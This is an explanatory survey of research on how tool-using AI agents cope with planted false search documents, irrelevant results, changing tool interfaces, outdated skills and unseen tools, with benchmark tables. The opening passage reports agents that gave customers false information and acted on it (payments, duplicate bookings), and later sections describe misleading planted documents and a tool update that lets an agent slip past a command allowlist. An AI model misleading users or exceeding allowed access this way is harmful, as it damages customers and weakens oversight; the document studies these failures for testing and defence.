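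Testers need to record the agent's final position separately. The agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end of 26 of the 27 flight-change runs where the evidence came late, but it still endorsed the report in 14 of the 17 where the evidence came in time. A scorer that reads only the last message would rate the late group far higher, although in both groups the agent had given the customer false information or acted on it. Testers also have to check the database, because withdrawing a false statement doesn't reverse a payment or cancel a second booking made because of it.

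## How does noisy retrieval affect agents?

A search tool can work correctly and still return bad information if the documents it finds contain errors. A single false document can do more harm than many irrelevant ones, especially if it contains a direct answer to the question.

### Four kinds of noise

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to change a flight, and the airline's current fee is $75.

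| Kind of document | Example | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A page about baggage fees | Ignores it |
| Outdated | Last year's fee page, which gives $50 | Checks the date and looks for a newer page |
| False | A travel blog that says changes are free | Checks the claim against the airline's own page |
| Conflicting | Two current airline pages, giving $75 and $90 | Finds out which one applies, or reports the conflict |

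Conflict occurs between documents, so placing a false or outdated page beside a correct one also creates a conflict. The cross-source conflicts in ToolBench-X are the equivalent for ordinary tools. Most tests use irrelevant or false documents. None of the experiments below isolates the effect of outdated documents, which are probably common in practice and often carry a date that shows they are old.

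### Adding passages or replacing them

Suppose a search returns ten passages, and two of them state the fee. A tester can add noise to these passages or replace them with noise.

| Method | Passages the model reads | Passages that state the fee |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10 | 2 |
| Add five irrelevant passages | 15 | 2 |
| Replace each passage with 30% probability | 10 | 2, 1 or 0 |

Adding passages leaves the evidence in place, so any drop in performance comes from distraction or from the longer prompt. Replacing passages can remove the evidence. In this example, both passages that state the fee disappear 9% of the time (0.3²), and if only one had stated it, that passage would disappear 30% of the time. When no remaining passage states the fee, the agent is right to say it can't find it.

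*SEEDS* (2026) proposes a way to choose which search results an agent reads. Its tests add same-topic distractors by replacing only passages that don't contain the answer. Plain ReAct agents still lost accuracy as the share of distractors grew, although some of the replaced passages may have held intermediate facts needed to reach the answer.

Adding a document to the searchable collection instead of the results can also hide evidence. When a search returns only the top five documents, the new document can push a useful one off the list.

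### Noise in single-pass retrieval

The simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches once, puts the passages into the prompt and has the model answer. The model can't search again, so these tests show how it handles the passages it receives.

*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) replaced retrieved passages with random ones. FLAN-T5-base, a small, old model, answered 500 questions in each of four set-ups. The study scored answers by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with the reference answer.

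| Chance of replacing each passage | Prompts that contain the answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.2% | 0.548 |
| 20% | 60.4% | 0.485 |
| 30% | 54.1% | 0.442 |

From the first row to the last, the share of prompts containing the answer fell by 19.5% and F1 fell by 19.3%. These similar drops suggest that the model did worse mainly because fewer prompts contained the answer, and that the random passages themselves did little harm.

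In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) added ten random irrelevant documents to the ten that each search returned. They tested several RAG methods, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, on three multiple-choice tasks. The added documents made no real difference to accuracy on a Python coding task, but most methods became clearly less accurate at matching descriptions to code changes and at checking claims from conversations.

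The model's own knowledge probably explains the difference. Without any documents, it answered 88% of the coding questions correctly, and retrieval didn't improve on that. On the other two tasks, where noise hurt performance, the model depended on the documents. It scored only 21% and 47% without them, and basic retrieval raised these scores to 76% and 72%.

In 2024, *The Power of Noise* by Cuconasu and colleagues reported that adding random documents sometimes improved a model's answers. The test by Nguyen and colleagues used different models and tasks, so it isn't a replication, but it shows that adding random documents isn't safe in general.

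A different test uses false passages. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, first asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B 100 questions about common misconceptions and other facts, without documents. Each model then answered the same questions with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly the first time but got wrong the second.

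| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 of 3 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 of 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Much of the loss occurred even with no false passages. The clean passages came from an automatic Wikipedia search, so some may not have answered the question. Going from no false passages to three raised the loss by 19 points for GPT-4o and about 15 for Llama. These increases are a better estimate of the harm from false information than the 57% and 56% in the last row. Llama did slightly worse with two false passages than with three, but the difference was only one question.

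### One false document in DRNoise

*DRNoise* (July 2026) is a benchmark of 100 tasks for deep research agents, which run many searches to answer a complex question. One task asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, so the agent has to find the suppliers' codes in a directory, match them to certificate records and compare scheduled arrival times with actual ones. These records lead to Brindle Components, as does a second chain of payment and gate records.

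The noisy version keeps all the records and adds one document, a short trade-press review that contradicts them by naming Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. Each search returns extracts from five documents, and the agent has up to 100 rounds.

The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model gave the planted false answer, counting only tasks it had solved in the clean version.

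| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the false document | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because it had few correct answers to begin with. Chance is a poor explanation for the other models' losses, since an agent that failed on a second attempt would rarely give the planted false answer. The ten yes/no tasks are an exception, because any valid wrong answer matches the planted one. But in one run, GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on at least 62 of the 71 other tasks it had solved.

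The effect also appeared in another scaffold, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%. With keyword search instead of search by meaning, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the document and gave the false answer to all 23 with it. GPT-5.4 switched its answer on 84% of its solved tasks when the claim appeared to come from a trade review, 83% when it appeared to come from an official audit report and 54% when it appeared to come from a hedged, anonymous forum post.

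Losses in real use will probably be smaller on average. Every noisy task contains a false document, and in the main test it is the only document that answers the question directly. In real use, a page that answers the question directly is often right, but the benchmark has no companion tasks in which the only direct answer is correct. When the testers replaced one chain of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, even with the false document still present.

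### Evidence not found and evidence not used

In one test, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one truthful record along with the false document in all 100 noisy runs. But it searched an average of 4.5 times, compared with 7.1 in the clean runs, and retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16 noisy runs, compared with 45 clean runs. It switched to the false answer on 68 tasks, and had retrieved a complete chain in 10 of them.

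This looks like a failure to find the evidence, but an incomplete chain doesn't prove that the agent had too little evidence to answer correctly. In the clean runs, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks but retrieved a complete chain in only 45, so it often succeeded without one. Disproving the false answer can also take less evidence than finding the right one. For example, a single late shipment is enough to rule out Orison Fabrication.

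Another test gives stronger evidence that the search is the main weakness. GPT-5.4 received all the records for each task in its prompt, so it didn't have to decide what to look for or when to stop. It solved all 100 tasks without the false document and 91 with it.

Three trajectories from *DRNoise* show GPT-5.4 failing either because it hadn't found the evidence or because it didn't use what it had found. In one, it stopped after two searches, before any record could settle the question. In another, the task required a branch whose battery storage was online in June, but GPT-5.4 chose one even though a record it had retrieved listed that branch's battery as under maintenance. In the third, it made nine searches and wrongly named Rook Machining as the supplier with no late deliveries. It had twice retrieved a record of a Rook shipment due at 11:30 and received at 12:06, and other records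 it retrieved identified the right supplier. The testers picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common each failure is.

GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 28 when its instructions included a general request to verify the answer. It rose to 67 when they warned more specifically that summaries may state an answer directly and that the agent should check them against the records. Like the warning in the ToolMaze tests, this one describes the exact trap, so its benefit may not carry over to other kinds of noise.

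### What agents do with bad search results

Unlike a single-pass system, an agent can search again, compare sources or decide that the evidence isn't good enough. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tested how twelve search agents used these options. It replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query. Depending on the setting, the documents could be irrelevant, false, or accurate but from a source that looked untrustworthy. The agents could make up to 100 tool calls for each of 400 questions.

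When every document was irrelevant, Search-R1, an agent built on a 7B model, gave confident wrong answers to 79% of the questions, up from 20% with good documents. Agents using GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini mostly declined to answer at low reasoning effort and kept searching until they ran out of calls at high effort. Declining is a good outcome because the documents no longer contained the answer. Across the three kinds of flaw, the average number of weighted tokens used per run rose from 10,900 to 20,500 when every document was flawed.

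Agents answered wrongly more often when given false documents than when given irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an 8B research agent, gave wrong answers in 34% of runs when all the documents were irrelevant and in 59% when they were all false.

Some apparent robustness came from memory. GPT-5 mini at medium effort correctly answered 60% of questions from HotpotQA, an older benchmark based on Wikipedia, even though every document about them was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions the models could rarely answer without searching, accuracy fell almost to zero. Testers should also ask each question without a search tool to see which ones the model can answer from memory.

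### How an early false lead steers the search

Searching again helps only if the new query finds something new. *BOUND* (2026) describes agents that pick up a related name from a retrieved page and start researching it instead, such as Lenard when the question was about Einstein. Each later query can look reasonable even though the agent is now answering a different question. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports that errors early in the search dominate failures on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. In *DeepRewind* (2026), a GPT-4o research agent started from the least plausible of five hypotheses, and later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the conclusions it had accepted.

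Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured this steering with fictional facts that no model could have memorised. In one test, the user added a wrong guess to the question and asked the agent to check it. GPT-5.6 Luna then retrieved evidence for the right answer 55.5 percentage points less often, and its accuracy fell by 43.5 points. Its queries tended to repeat the wrong name, so the keyword search returned documents containing it. GLM-5 retrieved the evidence as often as before, but its accuracy still fell by 21 points. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable loss.

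In another test, Xiao and Yu gave agents a history of ten fruitless steps. Qwen3-Next later switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long history of neutral steps. The gap was at most 17 percentage points for the other models.

Misleading material may do less harm when it arrives late. *HyperEyes* (2026), which presents an agent that searches with text and images, tested this by adding ten misleading snippets to the last search round of otherwise perfect runs. Accuracy fell from 100% to 90.6%. These results are only loosely comparable with those of *DRNoise*, because the snippets came from searches on related questions and didn't necessarily state a false answer.

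### Agents and single-pass systems under the same noise

Few experiments give an agent and a single-pass system the same noisy documents, but another of Xiao and Yu's tests comes closest. The first page of search results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came first than when the one supporting the right answer did. The increase ranged from 8 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The result for the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, was uncertain because some responses were missing. When the models received all the evidence in the prompt and couldn't search, the order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

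The two conditions differed in how much evidence the model saw, so this result may be weaker evidence against agents than it seems. The prompt contained three documents supporting the right answer and two supporting the wrong one. An agent had only three tool calls, so after one search it could open two documents. If it opened one from each side, the evidence was tied, and many models declined to choose. Repeating the test with more tool calls would show whether agents still follow the first result when they can open enough documents to see which answer the majority supports.

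Even when the sources are tied, an agent can avoid some errors by saying that they disagree. In runs where the wrong document came first and the agent had also opened the right one, MiniMax M2.5 chose the wrong answer 66% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 never did in 58 runs. Claude Opus 5's errors occurred when it hadn't opened the right document.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteDRAG*, compared an agent to single-pass retrieval on 2,193 questions about long documents, without added noise. On the harder of two benchmarks, only the agent was right on 6.7% of the questions, and only the single pass was right on 3.6%. On the other benchmark, these shares were 3.1% and 2.1%. The agent's extra searching therefore produced a small net gain, but it used 65% to 81% more tokens in answering.

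Chen and colleagues then kept all the original search results and added irrelevant ones, up to half the original number. Their own system, which uses an agent for about 80% of questions, lost 2.0 points on one benchmark and 1.5 on the other. TAP-RAG, another agentic system with the same answering model, lost about 2 points on the first and 6 on the second. How much accuracy an agent loses to irrelevant results therefore doesn't depend only on whether it can search again.

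## What happens when an API or its description changes?

An agent can usually handle a renamed parameter if the schema it reads is up to date. It has more trouble when similar tools are added to its list, when it works from an old copy of the interface, or when a call stays valid but does something different. These changes are known together as interface drift, and only some of them produce an error message.

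### How often real tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) tracked 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%. In weekly tests of remotely hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. Those tests don't distinguish an abandoned server from one whose interface changed, so the fall doesn't measure interface changes alone.

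*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared successive releases of 39 servers. Across 565 pairs of releases, it found 907 added tools and 1,197 cases where an existing tool's input schema changed. In 580 of those cases, every old call stayed valid. Popular third-party servers changed about five tools per release, while the official reference servers changed about one tool every four releases.

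### One tool before and after

Suppose the airline's developers rename a parameter of the lookup tool. The original (a made-up example, like the new version below) is:

```json
{
  "name": "get_reservation_details",
  "description": "Return a reservation. Example: reservation_id = K4XW2P",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"reservation_id": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["reservation_id"],
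    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The new version is:

```json
{
  "name": "get_reservation_details",
  "description": "Return a reservation. Example: reservation_id = K4XW2P",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"booking_ref": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["booking_ref"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The developers forgot to update the example in the description, so the text now contradicts the schema. A model that copies the example will write a call that no longer works.

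A schema validator is ordinary code that checks a call against the tool's schema before the call is sent. Here it would reject the old call, which lacks the required `booking_ref` field and includes a field the schema doesn't allow. If `booking_ref` were optional and the schema allowed extra fields, the old call would pass, and the server would probably ignore the booking code.

| Change | Example | Does a validator catch the mistake? |
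|---|---|---|
| Renamed parameter | `reservation_id` becomes `booking_ref` | Yes, if the new field is required or the schema forbids unknown fields |
| Reordered parameters | `origin` and `date` swap places | There is none to catch, since calls pass arguments by name |
| Stale description | The example keeps the old name | Only if the model's call breaks the schema |
| Similar tool added | `get_booking_summary` joins the list | No, if the call to the wrong tool is well formed |
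| Removed tool | The lookup tool disappears | Yes |
| Changed output | A date moves to another field, or from local time to UTC | It can catch the move if the tool has an output schema, but not the new time zone |
| Changed default or meaning | Leaving out the cabin used to keep the old cabin and now selects economy | No |

All of this holds only if the validator has the current schema. A scaffold that checks calls against an old copy will accept the outdated call and reject the correct one.

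An agent's stored information can also be out of date, whether it is a cached tool list, a note in long-term memory, or a saved skill (a written procedure that the agent reuses across tasks). Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, points out that stored usage patterns become invalid when an API changes, and that memory systems rarely track which version a record belongs to. An agent that relies on a saved skill first has to find out that the skill is wrong, while one that sees the new schema only has to read it carefully. Performance in one situation is therefore weak evidence of performance in the other.

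### Which part of the drift does the damage?

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested models that do see the new interface. They write an interface as I = (d, s, C), where d is the description, s the schema and C the set of tools shown to the model. Each drift operator changes one of these:

```
δ_d   adds outdated examples or marketing language to the description
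δ_s   renames or reorders parameters
δ_c   adds distractor tools with overlapping descriptions

Δ = δ_c ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d     (all three together)
```

The tools still do the same things, and the scorer translates the expected call into the new names, so a model that follows the current schema can still get every example right.

The main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small and open-weight. It answered 300 examples from DICE-BENCH, where the model has to extract a request from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The DICE-BENCH examples had mild drift with one distractor tool, and the BFCL examples had stronger drift with three distractors. On DICE-BENCH, the researchers also applied each operator separately.

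| Change | Original accuracy | Accuracy after drift | Net loss in examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 4 |
| Schema only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 2 |
| Distractor tool only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 14 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 15 |

The distractor accounts for nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The original accuracy varied by three examples between runs, so the smaller losses from changing descriptions and renaming could easily be due to chance.

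However, every DICE-BENCH example started with exactly one tool, so adding a distractor introduced a choice between tools. That is a bigger change than adding a fifteenth tool to an airline agent's fourteen. There is no similar breakdown for BFCL, where some examples offered several tools from the start.

With all the drift applied, the model failed 67 examples that it had solved with the original interface, counting both benchmarks. In 65 of them, its call was invalid or incomplete, such as one missing a tool name or a required field. The other two had a wrong argument value. None of the failures came from a well-formed call to a distractor tool, since the validator would have accepted it. The extra tools seem to have led the model to write broken calls rather than valid calls to the wrong tool.

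### Repairing the call

Broken calls are the kind of mistake that a validator can find. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a repair layer, SchemaShield-Lite, that works without retraining the model:

1. A validator checks the tool name, required fields and argument structure, and lists any errors.
2. If the call names no tool, the model chooses again from the visible tools.
3. The model receives the conversation, the tool's current fields, the faulty call and the errors, and writes one corrected call for that tool.

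In the main runs, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy under drift from 0.717 to 0.813 on DICE-BENCH and from 0.580 to 0.805 on BFCL. It didn't break any of the calls that were right both before and after the drift. Separate runs compared it with simpler methods.

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Send the same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Say the call was invalid and list the tool names | 0.753 | 0.625 |
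| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Plain retry is a weak baseline here because the models ran at temperature zero, where the same prompt mostly produces the same answer. The third row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that the specific error messages matter much more than a second attempt.

Some of the gain came from fixing failures unrelated to drift. The model had also failed 10 of the 29 repaired examples on DICE-BENCH, and 12 of the 45 on BFCL, with the original interface. This is how accuracy on DICE-BENCH could end up above its original level of about 0.76 after repair.

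The repair ran on 16% of the DICE-BENCH examples and 32% of the BFCL examples. It increased token use by 32.6% on DICE-BENCH and 47.1% on BFCL, and added about 3.5 seconds per example in a timed rerun on BFCL.

The repair helped some other models on BFCL much more than others. It raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's accuracy from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 0.635 to 0.665, because Llama 4 Scout often left out the tool name even when asked again. Drift lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840, and the repair brought it back to 0.860. GPT-4o mini was already an old model when the study came out, so current frontier models may lose little from this kind of drift.

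The researchers designed the drift themselves and checked it against 11 entries in the changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched the description or schema changes, three resembled added tools, and two were larger restructurings that the test leaves out. These entries show that such changes happen, but not how often.

The test also stops after a single call. In a full agent loop, the model could often correct itself from the server's error message, so SchemaShield-Lite might add much less. It also wouldn't fix wrong tool choices like those in *ToolRobustBench*, because a valid call to the wrong tool never triggers a repair.

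### Toolsets that change over several versions

*MCPEvol-Bench* tests longer tasks, with an average of 26 tools available and more than four tool calls needed. It has 201 tasks on 123 servers. Many old versions of the servers no longer run, so Liu and colleagues had a language model edit the servers' source code to make 11 kinds of change drawn from real version histories. These include adding, replacing, merging and deleting tools, changing parameters and rewriting descriptions. In one task about train tickets, the ticket tool gained a `minPrice` parameter and a longer explanation of how to name the departure station.

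Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding or modifying tools lowered performance, while removing redundant tools or parameters made almost no difference. The result for additions agrees with the DICE-BENCH experiment. Modifications did more harm than renames did in that experiment, probably because many of them changed how a tool works as well as its field names.

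The agents received the current tool descriptions at the start of each task, so they weren't following outdated instructions. The changed toolsets were themselves harder to use, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues wrote and checked the tasks with the original servers, which gives the original versions an advantage.

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built six successive versions of a large tool catalogue for *Δτ-Bench*. Between versions, they renamed tools, split one tool into several or merged several into one. They sometimes kept the old tool alongside its replacement and sometimes retired it. They also left some descriptions out of date. Automated tests confirmed that the new tools could still do what the old ones did.

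GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold had the best success rate, 42.3%. It reached 31.7% without Codex, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 30.0%. These figures don't measure the effect of change, because the tasks are hard in every version. The agent has to search a big catalogue and get missing details from a simulated user.

Other experiments used DeepSeek-V3.2 to test saved skills, with four methods that write them from past runs. All four methods helped in the first version. In the third and fifth versions, however, agents using skills from one method, AutoSkill, succeeded less often than agents with no skills.

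The gap looked worse on tasks whose shortest solution had just become longer. On these tasks in the third version, agents with AutoSkill or EvoSkill scored zero on a measure that combines success with efficiency, while agents without skills scored 11.11%. But one perfect run out of nine would give 11.11%, so the result may be based on very few runs.

Another experiment started each agent with the same skill library and varied how it was maintained. The table gives average success rates.

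| Skill library | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 33.9% | 39.6% |
| Rebuilt for every version | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| Updated step by step | 36.8% | 40.8% |

Updating the skill library step by step worked best and used 30% to 40% fewer maintenance tokens than rebuilding it. Still, not updating the library lowered scores by at most three points. Outdated skills may do limited harm when the agent can also see the current tools.

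### Finding outdated skills before they fail

A skill can mention dozens of versions, web addresses and settings, and most changes to them don't matter. A new version number in a comment is harmless, but the same number in an installation command may break the skill. SkillGuard, a monitor that Fan, Tian and colleagues present in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), uses a language model to pick out the details a skill depends on and checks only those.

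The DriftBench benchmark has 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. A language model proposed the change in 174 pairs, and the change came from real package registries and changelogs in another 107. These 281 pairs cover eight types of drift, including moved addresses, new versions, changed schemas and new authentication methods. The other 599 pairs are controls that should not raise an alarm, including 250 that change an actual value the skill doesn't rely on.

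SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 controls, while a simpler monitor that probed every value it found had a false-alarm rate of 40%. The tradeoff is that SkillGuard misses some drift. It detected 76% of known drifts with its best model, Qwen3.6-Plus (95% interval: 62% to 88%), and only 24% with Qwen3-235B-A22B.

In those tests, SkillGuard received the old and new values. In a live scan of 49 real skills, it had to find the changes itself. It flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 that the researchers had already labelled as outdated. A second look showed that the other two, apparent false alarms, had also drifted. SkillGuard missed 10 of the 22, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a skill still works.

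A skill is also easier to fix when the model knows exactly which assumption failed. Models given that information repaired the skill in 78% of cases, compared with 60% when given a plain description of the change and 10% when told only that the skill was stale. A repair passed the check if the new value appeared in the text and the old one didn't, so these figures don't prove that the repaired skills run. The check also suits simple replacements best. SkillGuard detected only 60% to 67% of schema, configuration and deprecation changes, and none of the three repairs to authentication steps succeeded.

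### The same call with a different effect

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates a repository, a storage space for code. An agent can call it with nothing but a name (the name here is made up):

```json
{"name": "create_repository", "arguments": {"name": "payroll-scripts"}}
```

Kim and Kang (2026) found in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that the same call requests a public repository in version 1.3 of the server and a private one in version 1.4. Both versions accept the call without returning an error.

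Upgrading is the safer direction. The danger comes when an agent reads version 1.4's description and correctly leaves out the `private` field, but its call reaches a server running version 1.3. This can happen while a company is replacing its servers one at a time, or after it returns to the old version because of a bug. Kim and Kang placed two old and two new servers behind software that distributed calls at random. Every call written for version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 produced a request for a public repository. Local recorders captured the requests, so no real repositories were created. Including `private: true` in the call prevented this.

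A delay can have the same effect. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote calls that left out the recipient, and the tool's default recipient changed while each call was waiting for permission. The server announced its new tool list, but the scaffold kept the arguments the model had already written. All 12 delayed calls went to the new default recipient.

The GitHub call is valid under both schemas, so checking it against either one finds no error. Comparing the two versions' tool definitions would reveal this change, because the new default appears there. But a schema describes which arguments a tool accepts, not what it does with them, and Kim and Kang also found changes that don't appear in the definitions. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, let a call modify data in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. Both versions gave the model the same interface for that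 tool.

Pinning a server's version prevents automatic updates, but its tools can still change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test calls to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed although the pinned versions stayed the same. A pinned server may still depend on an online service that changes, or install newer versions of other packages. Some of the new responses may have been harmless, but comparing schemas would not have detected any harmful ones.

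An update can also undermine a safety rule without breaking existing calls. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, which runs commands on a user's computer, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field, which lets the agent choose the command's interpreter. A rule that allows only certain commands may not hold under a different interpreter. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients and security scanners and found none that prompts the user to approve a tool again when its schema widens like this, though they couldn't determine the behaviour of two.

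### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

The direct way to find a change of meaning is to run the same inputs through the old and new versions and compare the results. This works only if the change affects the results for at least one of those inputs. For example, Python 3.12's `sum()` function adds floating-point numbers more accurately than earlier versions did. The sum of 0.5 and 0.25 is the same in both, but summing ten copies of 0.1 used to give 0.9999999999999999 and now gives 1.0. A program that compares new totals with stored ones could pass every test based on the first sum and still fail on the second.

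In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such gaps let faulty code through. They wrote 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) and the database program SQLite. In each affected task, an upgrade breaks a small program or changes its results, and a language model has to repair it. The repair then goes through a release check with a few visible inputs, and hidden tests determine whether it is correct.

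In the main experiment, models built their repairs from a fixed menu of code fragments, so the researchers could also run every possible repair. A check with typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5% without rejecting any more correct ones. With a larger menu, the percentages were 27.8% and 4.5%.

The table shows how many wrong repairs by each model passed the check, out of 456 attempts.

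| Model | Typical inputs | With the release-note input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 49 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 7 |

A model can also write the extra input. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note and a task description, without seeing the program, and these reduced the share of wrong repairs released to 7.0%. Two smaller models, tested on a harder menu, did worse at this.

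When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments, the release-note input still helped catch the open-weight models' mistakes. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3% to 11.3% for Qwen3.6. GPT-5.6 Luna made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to catch. Its share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%, based on just 23 wrong programs.

Models were less reliable at predicting the correct output. When gpt-oss-20b supplied both the input and the expected output for the tests, they rejected 61 of its 94 correct programs. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in the release check by running the old program on the old version and using its output as the reference.

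The study doesn't cover web APIs, where the method is harder to apply. A developer can keep an old copy of Python, but the old version of an online service may disappear on the day of the change. To compare the two versions, a tester has to record the old one's responses beforehand, including its responses to unusual inputs.

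## Can agents use tools they have never seen?

Agents can often use a tool they have never seen if it does a familiar job and its documentation is accurate. They do worse when they have to find the tool among thousands of others, or when new tools require a different order of steps from the one they learned in training.

### How to make a tool unseen

An unseen tool is one absent from the data used to train or tune the agent. A tester can leave tools out of the training data or disguise tools the agent already knows.

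| Design | Example | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out single tools | Train without the reservation lookup | The airline's other tools, which use the same terms and parameters |
| Hold out a category | Train without any baggage tools | The rest of the airline's tools |
| Hold out a domain | Train on airline tools, test on hospital tools | The pattern of searching, selecting and confirming |
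| Rename tools | `get_reservation_details` becomes `tool_07` | Everything except the name |

A held-out tool can closely resemble one in the training data. If the agent trained with a hotel's `fetch_booking`, which also takes a code and returns a booking, it has already practised much of what `get_reservation_details` requires. A random split divides many such pairs between the training and test sets. Grouping the tools by function and holding out whole groups makes such overlap less likely.

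Some tests also disguise tools only slightly. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, changes only the first word of each tool name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`. An agent could recognise the tool from the rest of the name.

For released models, outsiders rarely know which tools appeared in training. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss called `apply_patch`, a file-editing tool, 860 times when it was not available. The problem went away when the researchers added the tool from Codex. A tester who had introduced `apply_patch` as a new tool would have been measuring a habit the model already had. Asking the model which tools it knows is unreliable, because gpt-oss also mentioned more than 170 tool names from one family, most of them made up. Commercial models with secret weights and training data are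 even harder to check. Tools written after a model's release are safer to test with, but they can still resemble older ones.

### Finding, choosing and calling

An agent needs up to three skills to use a new tool. It has to find the tool if the library is too big for its prompt, choose it over similar tools, and write a correct call from the documentation. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent research, also separates finding tools in large libraries from adapting to unseen ones. A tester can check call writing alone by showing the model only the right tool, and can check choosing as well by showing a short list of tools.

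*Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a search system finds tools. The system, HYSET, picks them from ToolBench, a library with 13,860 usable API endpoints. It scores tools as a set, because scoring them one by one can miss part of a task. For a trip to Tokyo that needs a flight, a hotel, a weather forecast and a currency conversion, one-by-one scoring might return three flight tools and a hotel tool.

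The table shows how often the top five results included every tool the request needed, and how often an agent completed the task with the tools HYSET selected.

| Held out from training | All needed tools found | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 69.7% |
| Single tools | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| Whole categories | 65.3% | 58.2% |
| The whole domain | 62.0% | 54.9% |

Results got worse as the training data became less similar to the test. The two columns fell almost in proportion, which suggests the search caused most of the lost tasks. But the agent, ToolLLaMA-2-7B, had been tuned on ToolBench data, so tools that were new to the search system may have been familiar to the agent. The last column therefore doesn't show how well an agent calls unseen tools.

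A held-out tool can also leak into training as an example of a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues repeated the test without such examples and got similar results. With five labelled examples for each held-out category, the share of complete sets rose from 65.3% to 71.4%, compared with 76.6% after full training.

New tools are also at a disadvantage in a search because nobody has used them yet. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval* (2026) reports that adding examples of past use to the search index makes unused tools harder to find.

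### How much models rely on names

In 2024, some small models trained for tool calling relied heavily on function and parameter names. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these names in a benchmark with random strings. xLAM-1B-fc then performed much worse, although the descriptions still contained all the information it needed. Relying on names is risky because APIs can use the same name differently. A `timeout` parameter might take a number of seconds in one API and a string such as "10s" in another.

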